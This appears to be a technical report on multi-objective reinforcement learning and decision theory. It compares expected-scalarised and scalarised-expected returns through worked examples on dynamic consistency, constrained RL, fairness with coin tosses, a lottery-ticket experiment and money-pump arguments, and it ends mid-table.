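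Other methods learn from experience. Roijers and colleagues' 2018 method makes actions more likely according to the utility of the episode's whole return, including rewards from before the action. On the fishing task, policies given the accumulated reward as input did much better than policies without it. The newer method by Chouaki and colleagues predicts a distribution of future returns for each action, adds the accumulated return to each possible future return, and averages the utilities of the totals. Their convergence theorem cannot be right as stated, because its bound depends on the units of u. Halving u changes no choice and leaves the true rate of convergence the same, but it halves the bound. When u is a plain sum, the original bound is already exact, so the halved bound must be wrong.

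Learning is easier under ESR in one respect, because the utility of a single episode is an unbiased estimate of a policy's ESR score. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) note in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that samples typically give no unbiased estimate of how a change in the policy would affect the SER score. Every toss between A and B has a utility of 0, and averaging these zeros never gives the SER score of 2, so the agent must estimate the average return first.

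### Rewards after deployment

An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it learns. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state needs them for as long as it operates, because its policy takes the accumulated reward as an input. This is not a problem in a video game or in online trading. But engineers who train robots to fold clothes, open doors or handle liquids may measure rewards with thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers, which can be too expensive to install wherever the robot works. If those sensors fail, the robot can no longer follow its policy, even if it can still observe its surroundings perfectly. Rewards that engineers compute from a simulator's internal variables are not available in the real world.

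Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards. To show why engineers can't just add the model after the agent is trained, they use a version of their task in which the agent can instead choose a safe route at the start, with a guaranteed total of (3,3). An agent that observes the real rewards does better on the original route, scoring 4 rather than 3. But the reward model predicts the average, (2,2), for the first step of that route, so an agent relying on it can't tell which reward it received and scores only 2. Since the safe route is best without real rewards, Vamplew and Foale recommend using the model's predictions during training as well, so that the agent learns to choose that route.

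This works in their example but can fail in others, because a model that predicts average rewards averages them before u is applied, as SER does. Suppose the agent chooses between S and a single action that yields (4,0) or (0,4) with equal probability. The model replaces the random reward with (2,2), so an agent trained on its predictions takes the gamble, which has a true ESR score of 0. A safer approach is to calculate utility from the real rewards during training and hide those rewards only from the policy. Vamplew and Foale suggest adapting existing methods for agents that have more information in training than in use, which could make this approach possible.

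## How the preferred plan changes once chance is settled

In many tasks, the agent acts after some chance events have happened. An SER agent may then prefer a different option from the one it planned.

Suppose a fair coin is tossed first. On heads the agent chooses between A = (4,0) and S = (1,1), and on tails it chooses between B = (0,4) and S. Utility is again the smaller component. A plan specifies a choice for each result, so there are four deterministic plans.

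| Plan | Average return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on heads, B on tails | (2,2) | 2 | 0 |
| A on heads, S on tails | (2.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S on heads, B on tails | (0.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S on both | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

Before the toss, SER gives the highest score, 2, to taking A on heads and B on tails (the coin plan). Always choosing S scores 1. If the agent applies u afresh after the toss to the returns that are still possible, A scores 0 on heads and B scores 0 on tails, while S scores 1 in both cases. The agent then prefers to abandon the coin plan for S whichever way the coin lands.

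After heads, B is no longer available, so nothing offsets A's zero on the second objective. Randomising doesn't help, because taking A with probability p gives an expected return of (1 + 3p, 1 − p), which scores 1 − p and is best at p = 0.

The conflict does not depend on the coin being fair. If heads has a probability of only 0.1, the best plan takes A on heads and B on tails one time in nine. It averages (1.2, 1.2), which still beats always choosing S. In general, the best plan scores 1 plus twice the probability of the less likely side, so it beats always choosing S unless one side is certain, even though S is always better after the toss.

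An ESR agent chooses S throughout. It scores a plan as half the expected utility after heads plus half the expected utility after tails, and its choice after heads affects only the first term. The best plan therefore combines the best choice after heads with the best choice after tails. In longer tasks, this holds only if u is applied to the total of all rewards, including those received before the chance event.

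### Hammond's argument

The economist Peter Hammond used conflicts of this kind to argue for the independence axiom. He told Mongin (2019), in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond*, that the idea came to him in 1980 while he was travelling between two conferences in France. His earlier work had dealt with choices made in stages without risk, and he realised that adding chance events to the same decision trees would yield independence. The argument has three premises, given here in the form that Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, use:

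- Separability of the future: a choice depends only on what can still happen.
- Dynamic consistency: at each later choice, the agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start.
- Reduction: the agent ranks plans exactly as it ranks the lotteries they produce.

Suppose the agent prefers X to Y. Take any lottery Z and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, and consider a tree in which the agent receives Z with probability 1 − p and otherwise chooses between X and Y.

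1. If X and Y were the only options and there were no earlier chance event, the agent would choose X.
2. By separability, it also chooses X when it reaches that choice in the tree, because Z is no longer possible there.
3. By dynamic consistency, "choose X" must be the better plan at the start. If "choose Y" were better or equally good, it would be a best plan that the agent is unwilling to carry out.
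4. By reduction, the agent must rank the two plans as it ranks the mixtures pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z. It therefore prefers the mixture with X, as independence requires.

To apply this to SER, let X be S, Y be A, Z be B and p be ½. The agent prefers S to A, but at the start it scores "choose A" at 2 and "choose S" at 0.5, so it must violate at least one of the premises. ESR satisfies all three, provided outcomes are whole totals.

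The argument requires p to be above 0. If p were 0, the agent could never reach the choice between X and Y. Both plans would then yield Z for certain, so reduction would make them equally good, and the other two premises would make the agent indifferent between X and Y, whatever they were. Hammond excludes zero-probability branches for this reason.

Hammond labels his axioms differently. His "dynamic consistency" is what this report calls separability. It requires an agent at a choice inside a tree to find the same moves acceptable as it would if the part of the tree from that point on were a new problem. His "consequentialist" axiom covers both reduction and carrying out the best plan, and a further axiom requires the theory to apply to all finite trees, or at least to enough of them for the proof. When Hammond tells Mongin that his critics Mark Machina and Ned McClennen deny dynamic consistency,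 he means that they deny separability.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

An SER agent can respond to the conflict in three ways, each of which gives up a different premise.

A naive chooser picks whatever looks best at each step. *Risk*, a chapter of course notes on decision theory, calls this approach myopic because it treats each choice as the only one the agent will ever face. In the coin tree, a naive chooser adopts the coin plan but then takes S after either result, so it violates dynamic consistency.

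A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed when it plans. It uses backward induction, which means reasoning from the end of the tree to the start. It would take S whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the coin plan is not available to it. It plans to take S from the beginning and does so.

A resolute chooser keeps to the plan that was best at the start. It takes A on heads and B on tails, even though S would score higher if the chooser reevaluated the remaining options. It gives up separability, because its choice on heads depends on what it would have done on tails.

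| Chooser | Plan before the toss | On heads | On tails | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | A on heads, B on tails | S | S | (1,1) |
| Sophisticated | S on both | S | S | (1,1) |
| Resolute | A on heads, B on tails | A | B | (2,2) |

Bradley and Stefánsson classify the sophisticated chooser as rejecting reduction, because it chooses the plan of always taking S over the coin plan even though it ranks the coin plan's lottery higher. They count it as dynamically consistent because it carries out the plan it chose, and its later choices depend only on what can still happen. But they note that the economist Marciano Siniscalchi treats dynamic consistency as a property of preferences instead of choices. By that definition a sophisticated chooser can still be inconsistent, since it would like to follow the coin plan before the toss but not afterwards.

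Someone can also reject reduction directly, by holding that a plan's value depends on more than the final probabilities, for example on when the chance events happen. Bradley and Stefánsson defend people who care about chances for their own sake and argue that such people may reject both reduction and separability.

Hammond has two worries about giving up separability. The first is that an agent who may treat a choice inside a tree differently from the same choice on its own could also do so in trees without chance, and then his argument for a consistent ranking of outcomes would fail too. This is not a serious problem for a resolute SER agent, because when nothing is random, the agent ranks the available outcomes by their utility, and the outcomes it passed up earlier don't affect that ranking. The second worry is harder to dismiss. Every tree that an agent faces continues some longer history,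 so a theory of resolute choice must specify which earlier chance events and resolutions still count.

The naive and sophisticated choosers end up with the same return in the coin tree, but adding a decision before the toss can give them different returns. Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed (1.5, 1.5) instead of entering the tree. The naive chooser declines because it expects to follow the coin plan, which scores 2, but it ends up with S. The sophisticated chooser foresees that it would end up with S, so it takes the (1.5, 1.5). The resolute chooser declines and follows the coin plan. An ESR agent takes the (1.5, 1.5) under all three procedures, because its best plan in the tree scores only 1 and it would carry that plan out.

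The same three procedures appear in finance. The investor in Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's model wants high average wealth and low variance. A resolute investor commits at the outset to the best overall plan, which sets a target that depends on initial wealth and puts less money into shares as wealth rises towards it. A sophisticated investor treats decisions at different dates as moves in a game between successive selves, and the amount in shares then doesn't depend on current wealth. A naive investor optimises each period separately.

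Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz compare the committed and sophisticated investors in an example with a single share, which each period returns either four times the interest rate or minus the interest rate, with equal chances. With the weight on average wealth set to 1, the improvement in the investor's objective over holding only a safe bond is 1.04ᴺ − 1 for the committed investor and 0.04N for the sophisticated one, where N is the number of periods. The two are equal for one period, but they are about 1.19 and 0.80 after 20 periods and about 6.11 and 2 after 50. An investor who cannot commit therefore loses more as the horizon grows, much as the gap between compound and simple interest widens over time.

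### Limits on average cost

The same reversal occurs in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. This is a form of SER because the limit applies to the average cost, not the cost of each episode.

Suppose expected cost can be at most 1, and half of all episodes reach a risky state. There the agent can take an option with a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, or pass, with no reward or cost. The other episodes also have no cost. At the start, a plan to take the option has an expected cost of ½ × 2 = 1, which is within the limit. Once the agent reaches the risky state, the expected cost of taking the option is 2, which exceeds the same limit. The agent could then take the option with probability at most ½.

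This also violates independence. Passing is better than taking the option for certain, because the option exceeds the limit. But if each is mixed evenly with an outcome that costs nothing, the mixture with the option is better.

Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that the only optimal policy under such a limit can violate Bellman's principle, which says that an optimal policy is still optimal from every state it later reaches. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) reproduce his example, with its numbers, in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. With probability ½, the process enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the agent does. Otherwise, the agent chooses between an option that earns 10 per step and one that earns 20 but puts the process in bad states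 10% of the time. In advance, the limit rules out the option that earns 20, because the expected share would be ½ × 20% + ½ × 10% = 15%. On arrival, the agent prefers that option, because 10% is within the limit. The reversal here goes the other way, from forbidden to permitted.

Chong and colleagues show that the original policy is still optimal at a later state if one adjusts the limit there. For a state that the process reaches with probability q, the adjusted limit is

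(original limit − (1 − q) × average cost elsewhere) / q.

In the example with the risky state, the adjusted limit is (1 − 0)/½ = 2, which allows the option. In Haviv's example it is (12.5% − ½ × 20%)/½ = 5%, which rules out the better-paid option. An agent that uses the adjusted limit is a resolute chooser, because the limit depends on what happens in branches the agent can no longer reach.

Chong and colleagues use a lottery player to show how strange the adjusted limit can be. The player wants the expected share of time spent broke to be at most 0.3. Losing the lottery and living sensibly leads to a share of 0.2, which leaves some of the limit unused. If the chance of winning is 1%, the adjusted limit after a win is (0.3 − 0.99 × 0.2)/0.01 = 10.2. No share of time can exceed 1, so the limit no longer rules anything out, and the best plan is to squander the winnings. The limit allows this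 because a win is so unlikely, not because the player has more money.

A fixed penalty per unit of cost can avoid the reversal. Under the conditions of their theorem, the optimal policy maximises reward minus this penalty at every state it can reach. In the example with the risky state, the option is worth taking at any penalty below 5, both in advance and on arrival. The agent changes its mind only if it recalculates the penalty on arrival, when keeping expected cost to 1 requires a penalty of at least 5. With a fixed penalty, the agent ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of reward and cost, which satisfies independence.

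Haviv preferred to limit the cost of each run rather than the average cost, which, like ESR, judges runs individually. With a limit of 1 per run, the agent may not choose the option that costs 2, whether it decides in advance or on arrival. However, no policy can satisfy such a limit in Haviv's own example, because half the runs spend 20% of their time in bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues propose applying limits only to the parts of the process that the agent can affect. The option with the higher reward is then acceptable both in advance and on arrival.

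McMahan and Zhu, in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter rule, under which the agent must stay within its budget at every moment of a run. The agent can't choose well from the current state alone, so their policies also track accumulated cost, just as ESR agents track accumulated reward. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead measures risk in a way that is consistent from one step to the next, and uses Haviv's example to show that the resulting plan needs no revision.

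A limit that applies only at the start also makes planning harder. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that knowing the cost so far is not enough to find the best action after a given history. Whether an action is allowed also depends on what the policy will cost after other histories, so the agent can't solve the parts of the problem separately and combine the answers.

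### Fixed policies and agents that plan again

Whether a learning system shows the reversal depends on when it applies u. Policy-gradient methods adjust all of a policy's choices together to raise its score, measured from the start of the episode. Under SER, such a method can learn to take A on heads and B on tails. The trained policy then takes those actions without recalculating their utility after the toss. It therefore acts like a resolute chooser, but without forming an intention and keeping it.

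A planner that replans at each state, treating that state as the new starting point, takes S after either result. It is naive if it assumes it will follow its latest plan, and sophisticated if it models its own future replanning. Replanning alone does not cause the reversal, because a planner that keeps scoring complete plans from the original starting point, including the branch that did not happen, will carry out the coin plan. The starting point matters in further training too. If engineers continue training the policy on episodes that begin after the coin has landed heads, SER scores only those episodes, and the policy will learn to take S.

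Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate the value of each action in each state and choose actions state by state. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, reported that these methods may miss the best SER policy when transitions between states are random, and may even settle on a policy that another one beats on some objective without losing on any. A later study tests this on a task called Space Traders, in which a ship delivers goods to another planet and returns with the payment. Each way, the agent can take a slow, safe route, a faster direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time and succeeds 85% of the time. The agent should minimise the average time while completing at least 88% of missions. The best policy that does not randomise takes the direct route out and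 the safe route back.

In this task all three kinds of chooser behave differently:

| Chooser | Way out | Way back | Missions completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.6 |
| Sophisticated | Safe | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Resolute | Direct | Safe | 90% | 14.5 |

Once the ship has reached the other planet, the risk of the outward trip is over. If the chooser now judges the return trip on its own, the direct route back meets the 88% requirement and is faster than the safe one. The naive chooser switches to the direct route and misses the target for the whole mission. The sophisticated chooser expects to take the direct route back, so it takes the safe route out. Its policy completes no more missions than the resolute chooser's and takes 5.4 units longer.

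*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* reports 20 training runs of 20,000 episodes for each learner. The basic learner found the best policy once and the sophisticated chooser's policy 13 times. This learner does take past rewards into account, but a successful outward trip earns nothing on the mission objective by either route, so the accumulated reward does not reflect the risk. Random variation in the value estimates explains some of the other failures. When the researchers gradually reduced the learning rate to remove that variation, the learner settled on the sophisticated chooser's policy, which is not the best one, in all 20 runs.

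A learner that committed to a whole policy at the start of each episode did much better. It found the best policy in 14 of 20 runs with a constant learning rate, and with a falling rate it failed only once across all versions of the task. Two other remedies worked in the original task with a falling rate but not in general. The first was a penalty for failed missions, which lets the learner carry forward the risk of the outward trip. It stopped working when an extra state delayed the penalty. The second combined the value of each action with the average return of episodes that never reach the current state. A resolute chooser needs this information, but the learner gathered it partly from exploratory episodes, which distorted the averages, and it chose the wrong policy when the travel times were different.

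Committing to whole policies is practical only in tiny tasks. Space Traders has two states with three actions each, so it has nine deterministic policies, but a task with 20 such states would have about 3.5 billion. The researchers therefore recommend looking at policy-gradient methods, which don't have to list the policies or choose separately in each state. They also suggest earlier work may have missed the problem because standard test tasks contain so little randomness. In the first widely used set of four, three were deterministic and the fourth had one state with random results.

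## Is changing the plan a fault?

A mother has one treat that she can't divide and two children, Abby and Ben, whom she likes equally. She would rather toss a coin than pick one of them. Abby wins the toss. Ben then points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abby the treat, so by her own preferences she should toss again. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, used this example to discuss whether someone who violates independence must keep changing plans.

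Let each child's expected share of the treat be one objective, and let u be the smaller of the two shares. At the start, tossing a coin scores ½ and giving the treat to either child scores 0. If Abby wins the toss and the parent then applies u afresh, the scores are the same as before, so the parent tosses again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so nobody ever gets the treat.

Machina's parent refuses and tells Ben that he has already had his chance. On this view, a risk that someone has borne still counts after it is over. The parent is a resolute chooser because she judges the rest of her plan together with the branch that did not occur. Fleurbaey makes a related point about two claimants, Ann and Bob. If an earlier coin toss picked Ann, giving her the prize now is plausibly as good as tossing a coin for it.

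Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, apply the idea to the person who loses. A random device offers a whole pie to one of two players, with equal chances. One player, the responder, can then accept or reject the result, and if she rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who considers only the result may reject an offer of nothing as unfair, but one who considers the procedure accepts it because she had an equal chance of winning the whole pie.

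Ben could still ask why a chance that came to nothing should matter now. Bradley and Stefánsson offer an answer.

### Chances as benefits

Bradley and Stefánsson argue that people may value chances (objective probabilities, not degrees of belief) for their own sake as well as for what they lead to. They suggest that the chances of many goods have diminishing marginal value, so a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself.

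Suppose a chance p of getting the good is worth √p. Giving the good to one person outright is worth 1, while a fair toss between two people is worth 2 × √½, or about 1.41. If the good has a value of 1, each person's chance equals their expected benefit, so this is SER with the sum of square roots as u.

Someone with these values would rather not learn how the coin landed before deciding who gets the good on heads and who gets it on tails. Once she knows the result, she can't use that toss to give anyone an equal chance. Critics take avoiding information in this way as a sign of irrationality. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this criticism begs the question, because the avoidance follows directly from caring about chances.

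In Diamond's kidney example, keeping to the toss is easy, since the decision maker doesn't mind who gets the kidney. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore add a third person and a small cost. The decision maker can give a good to Ruth or toss a coin between Bill and Gwen (the names are added here). The cost reduces what Bill or Gwen receives. With a cost of 0.1, the options are as follows:

| Option | (Ruth, Bill, Gwen) on heads | (Ruth, Bill, Gwen) on tails | Expected benefits | SER, sum of square roots |
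|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ruth | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Toss between Bill and Gwen | (0, 0.9, 0) | (0, 0, 0.9) | (0, 0.45, 0.45) | 1.34 |

The toss scores higher in advance, and with this u it would do so for any loss below ½. But if the decision maker can still choose Ruth after the coin lands, giving the good to the winner at that point scores √0.9, or about 0.95, while giving it to Ruth scores 1, so Ruth is now the better choice whichever way the coin landed.

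A sophisticated chooser foresees this. She expects to give the good to Ruth however the coin lands, so she sees no point in tossing it and plans to give the good to Ruth from the start. If she also ranks plans exactly as she ranks their lotteries, she must choose Ruth even when she can't revisit the decision. So it seems that a sophisticated person can never act on a concern for equal chances. Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, because people do use coin tosses to treat each other fairly, even though they could go back on the result.

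Their explanation is that the toss benefits Bill and Gwen before the coin lands, by giving each of them a chance. Part of that benefit doesn't depend on who wins, but the decision maker destroys that part if she gives the good to Ruth after all. Keeping to the result is therefore the best choice after the toss as well as before it, provided she loses little by doing so. She can foresee that she will keep to it, so she is both sophisticated and resolute. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this combination wise choice.

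### Why not toss again?

The parent can answer Ben with the same reasoning. If she tosses again after Abby's win, Abby gets the treat only by winning twice, with probability ¼, while Ben gets it by winning either toss, with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾. The second toss would therefore undo the equality that the first one created. Another possible reason, which Bradley and Stefánsson mention and consider compatible with theirs, is that the winner of the toss owns the good, so the loser no longer has a claim to it.

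The figures of ¾ and ¼ assume that Ben would have kept the treat if he had won the first toss. If the parent would then have given Abby a second toss, each child still has an overall chance of ½. So the argument from unequal chances rules out a second toss for Ben alone, but not a rule of always tossing twice. That rule gives the same chances as a single toss, so a parent who judges the whole plan has no reason to adopt it. The argument from ownership is stronger here, because it implies that the first result is binding unless the parent announced two tosses in advance.

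Wanting to toss later is more reasonable than wanting to toss again. If hope counts towards how well a life goes, as Fleurbaey allows, a later toss makes the two lives less unequal, because both people live with equal prospects for longer.

### What keeping to the result preserves

Breaking the plan may not destroy a benefit. Once the coin has landed heads, Gwen won't get the good, whether it goes to Bill or to Ruth. If she benefited this morning from having a chance, nothing that happens this afternoon can change that.

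The argument works better if Gwen's chance depended on what the decision maker was going to do. If the decision maker was always going to choose Ruth, neither Bill nor Gwen ever had a chance, and the toss was a pretence. A settled policy of honouring tosses makes the chances real. This reasoning is weaker against a single unpredictable lapse, because Bill and Gwen may have had real chances beforehand. Bill can still complain that he won the toss and got nothing, but that complaint rests on ownership rather than on the value of chances.

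The account also has a problem, which depends on how one describes the outcomes. If an outcome records only how much of the good each person gets, keeping to the toss violates separability of the future, because the reason for choosing Bill over Ruth is partly a chance that has passed. If an outcome also records the chances people had, the choice is forward-looking. The decision maker compares an outcome in which Bill gets the good after a fair toss with one in which Ruth gets it and the result of the toss is ignored. But then the outcomes in the original one-off choice must also include the chances, and preferring the toss no longer violates dominance.

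Bradley and Stefánsson accept either description, since both make the concern for chances consistent over time. The difference matters for SER because only the narrow description gives the agent a reason to break independence, while expected utility can accommodate the richer one. Trautmann (2009) uses a richer description to analyse the parent's choice within expected utility theory. Each child judges the fairness of the procedure by comparing expected payoffs, and this judgement is part of the child's own utility.

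### When nobody receives the chance

In the earlier tree, the agent chooses between A = (4,0) and S = (1,1) on heads, and between B = (0,4) and S on tails. If the two components are benefits to two people with equal claims, then after heads the first person has won a fair toss and the second has had a fair chance. Switching to S would take 3 from the winner to give 1 to the loser, and Bradley and Stefánsson's argument supports keeping to A.

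Now suppose the components are speed and safety on a single car journey. Nobody benefited from the chance of a safe trip, so breaking the plan takes nothing from anyone, and the argument gives the agent no reason to keep to A.

Bradley and Stefánsson's treatment of the Allais paradox supports this limit. The second Allais choice is between a 10% chance of five million and an 11% chance of one million. Suppose a draw first settles whether the person is in the 89% of cases that pay nothing under both options. If she is not, she chooses between a certain million and a 10/11 chance of five million. If her aim is to avoid risk or regret, taking the certain million does that, whatever chance events came before. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore think she should plan to take it, even though she would pick the 10% chance of five million in a one-off choice. She gives up reduction instead of separability,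 because she ranks the plans differently from the lotteries they produce.

They reach the same conclusion about people who dislike unknown probabilities, as in Daniel Ellsberg's bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Learning which urn the ball will come from can change how much a person knows about the odds, and keeping to the old plan would ignore that change. The earlier chance event leaves no benefit worth protecting in either case. By the same reasoning, an SER agent that pursues speed and safety on a single journey should plan as a sophisticated chooser does and take S from the start.

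Repeated runs provide a different reason to keep to the coin plan. If the agent will face the tree a hundred times and the returns add up, the B that offsets today's A will actually occur in about half the runs, rather than being only something that might have happened. The coin plan therefore does better than always taking S. An agent that applies u to one run alone ignores the other ninety-nine. That is a mistake even if choices should depend only on the future, since most of the runs may still be to come and the returns from earlier ones count toward the final total.

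*On The Independence Axiom* defends resolute choice more broadly, comparing it to honouring a commitment that has become burdensome but was the best one overall when the agent made it. People usually have a further reason to honour commitments, such as someone else's reliance on them. The agent on the single car journey has no such reason, and if it is resolute, it gets a utility of 0 after either result, when it could have had 1. The critic of SER also disputes that the plan was best overall.

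### An experiment with lottery tickets

Trautmann and Wakker predicted that many people would judge the whole procedure before a chance event but only the result afterwards. In *When Fair Isn't Fair* (2020), Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues tested for such reversals in a laboratory at the University of California, San Diego. The experiment had 702 participants across all its versions.

In each task, twenty lottery tickets determined which of two poor Kenyan families would receive a $10 donation. A computer had already divided ten of the tickets between the families, and the participant divided the other ten. Participants saw photographs of a group of possible recipients but did not know which family was which, so they had no reason to favour either.

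Suppose the computer gave eight tickets to the first family and two to the second. A participant could equalise the families' overall chances by giving two to the first and eight to the second, which is the ex ante fair division. In some tasks, participants then learned that the winning ticket was one of their own ten, though not which one, and were unexpectedly allowed to divide those ten again. Splitting them five and five, the ex post fair division, gives the families equal chances from that point on. But it raises the first family's overall chance to 65%, because the computer's eight tickets out of 20 give it 40% and five of the participant's tickets add 25%.

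The 239 participants in the four main groups made 478 decisions that they could later revise. In 44.3% of these decisions, they first chose the ex ante fair division and then switched to the ex post fair one. They kept the ex ante fair division, as Machina's parent would, in only 17.2%. When the computer had given all ten of its tickets to one family, the switch produced overall chances of ¾ and ¼, the same inequality that Bradley and Stefánsson cite against a second toss.

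Participants with experience dividing tickets from both points of view still switched, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Among participants who had previously made only ex ante decisions, the share of choices revised fell from 75.8% to 64.7% after the first round of revisions, then rose to 67.6% by the fourth. Many participants also cared about the revision. In a separate group, participants kept their new division in 56% of tasks even though doing so reduced the donation by ten cents.

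An ESR agent that treats the families alike would not have these preferences. It is indifferent between all divisions, because exactly one family wins whatever the participant does. A naive SER agent would make the switch, because it wants equal chances and recalculates them after the news. Andreoni and colleagues used two tests to distinguish this explanation from another, that people apply a simple rule of equal treatment to whatever situation they face.

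The first test was whether participants wanted to bind themselves. A further 72 people made four rounds of decisions with revisions, and in four more rounds they could give up the option to revise. They strictly preferred to give it up 40.6% of the time and to keep it 30.2% of the time, and were otherwise indifferent. Those who had switched from the ex ante to the ex post fair division at both opportunities chose to give it up only 17% of the time and to keep it more than half the time, which suggests that most of them did not see their revisions as a weakness. Those who had never revised chose to give it up more than 65% of the time, perhaps to avoid answering the same question twice.

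In the second test, 46 people gave instructions in advance for the case in which one of their own tickets won. Someone who wants equal overall chances should repeat the first division, because it already determines who wins with each ticket. But 16% of the instructions equalised the overall chances, while 57% split the participant's tickets evenly. People therefore planned the switch before they knew which ticket had won.

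Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for a simple moral rule, although the demand for commitment suggests that some participants were inconsistent by their own standards. Participants who switched generally said they were trying to equalise chances in both decisions, and several explained the change with phrases such as "Same as before". Neither a naive nor a resolute SER agent would plan the switch in advance, so the experiment shows that people care about equal chances but not that they use SER.

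Following such a rule can still cause problems, as in Andreoni and colleagues' example of health insurance. It may seem fair in advance that everyone can buy insurance at a reasonable price while healthy. Once some uninsured people fall ill, it may seem fair to make insurers cover them affordably too. But if people expect this, they have less reason to buy insurance before they get sick.

### From behaviour to rationality

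The fact that many people switch does not make switching rational. *On The Independence Axiom* draws the same distinction for the Allais paradox, where it is uncontroversial that people violate independence but disputed whether they are right to do so. Andreoni and colleagues likewise say they study the moral criteria people use and do not derive criteria for judging whether a choice is ethical.

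The switch could be a common mistake, since people often struggle to combine successive chances into one overall probability. Andreoni and colleagues leave open whether participants failed to notice the effect on overall chances or noticed it and did not mind. They found similar behaviour in a task with simpler probabilities, so difficulty with the arithmetic is probably not the whole explanation. Researchers would learn more by showing participants the overall chances of ¾ and ¼ and asking whether they still wanted to switch. Their answers would reveal what they value on reflection, but showing that a rational agent must value the same thing would take a further argument.

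Evidence about behaviour can, however, test factual claims in the philosophical arguments. If people who change their plans saw this as a failure of self-control, those who switched most often should have been the most eager to commit to a plan, but they were not. The results also count somewhat against Bradley and Stefánsson's remark that people regularly succeed in using coin tosses to treat each other fairly, since many participants undid a fair division as soon as they could. But neither family had won at that point. Participants might be less willing to toss again once Abby has the treat, since that could mean taking it from her.

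## Can such an agent be made to pay for nothing?

An agent can lose by changing its plans. If it pays to adopt a plan and then pays again to abandon it, it may end up with what it had at the start, minus both payments.

Suppose an SER agent holds S = (1,1), and its utility is the smaller component of its return. A trader makes the agent one offer before a fair coin toss and another after.

1. Before the toss, the trader offers to replace S with the coin plan, which pays A = (4,0) on heads and B = (0,4) on tails. The fee is 0.1 on each objective. The average return would be (1.9, 1.9), which scores 1.9, while S scores 1, so the agent accepts.
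2. The coin lands heads, and the agent now holds (3.9, −0.1). The trader offers S back for another 0.1 on each objective, which would leave the agent with (0.8, 0.8). A naive agent applies u afresh, compares 0.8 with −0.1, and accepts.

If the coin lands tails, the agent holds (−0.1, 3.9) and buys S back for the same reason. It ends with (0.8, 0.8) either way, although it could have kept (1, 1) by refusing both offers.

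The agent can lose even if it knows what is coming. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, counts a pump as evidence of irrationality only if the agent knows in advance which choices it will face, since anyone can lose to a trader who knows more. A naive chooser with this knowledge compares complete plans. Accepting the first offer and refusing the second scores highest, at 1.9, so the agent accepts the first offer intending to refuse the second, but changes its mind after the coin lands.

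The fees could be much higher. The agent accepts any first fee below 1, because the coin plan scores 2 and S scores 1. It also accepts any second fee below 1, because S scores 1 more than A or B. The trader can therefore take almost 2 on each objective and leave the agent with little more than (−1, −1). The trader can then start again with a new coin. Equal fees on both objectives lower every option's score by the same amount, so past losses never make this agent more cautious.

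An ESR agent refuses the first offer because the coin plan would leave it with a utility of −0.1 whether the coin lands heads or tails. More generally, no finite series of offers can pump an ESR agent whose utility falls whenever it loses on every objective. Each trade it accepts raises its expected utility, and its expected utility before a coin toss equals the average of its expected utilities after the toss. It must therefore end up better off on average than it started, whereas a pump would leave it worse off in every case.

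This protection depends on applying u to the total return, including rewards already earned. In Rodriguez-Soto's example of the certain 19 and the gamble, an ESR agent that ignored the 10 it had already earned would pay a small fee in advance for the gamble and another to get the 19 back.

The proof also requires the series of offers to end. Suppose a trader offers a little more money at every step, forever, but anyone who accepts every offer must return it all and pay a penalty. An expected utility maximiser that judged each offer separately would accept them all and lose money. Gustafsson replies that foresight prevents this, because an agent that expected to accept every later offer would do better to refuse the first.

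### What foresight costs

A sophisticated SER agent foresees that it would buy S back, so it refuses the first offer and keeps (1,1). It loses nothing to the trader but gives up a plan it scores at 1.9, or at 2 without the fee.

A different scheme can still make it pay. Suppose the agent already holds the coin plan and knows that after the toss the trader will offer S in exchange for A or B, at no charge. It expects to accept, so the plan is now worth only 1 to it. Before the toss, the trader offers to cancel the later swap for a fee of 0.5 on each objective. Paying would leave an average return of (1.5, 1.5), so the agent pays. It ends with (3.5, −0.5) or (−0.5, 3.5), although it could have kept (4, 0) or (0, 4) without paying by turning down the swap.

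In Gustafsson's version of this scheme, the Independence Money Pump, the later swap is available on only one side of the chance event. If the trader will offer S only on heads, the SER agent expects S on heads and B on tails, which averages (0.5, 2.5) and scores 0.5. It would therefore pay up to 1.5 to cancel the offer, compared with 1 when the swap is available on both sides.

The agent would also pay not to learn how the coin landed, because without that information it would compare S with the whole coin plan and turn down the swap. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) groups paying to avoid information with money pumps, since in both cases the agent follows a strategy that is clearly worse than another available one.

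The two schemes have these results:

| Agent | Starts with S; each swap costs 0.1 | Starts with the coin plan; can pay 0.5 to cancel a free swap |
|---|---|---|
| Naive SER | (0.8, 0.8) | (1,1) |
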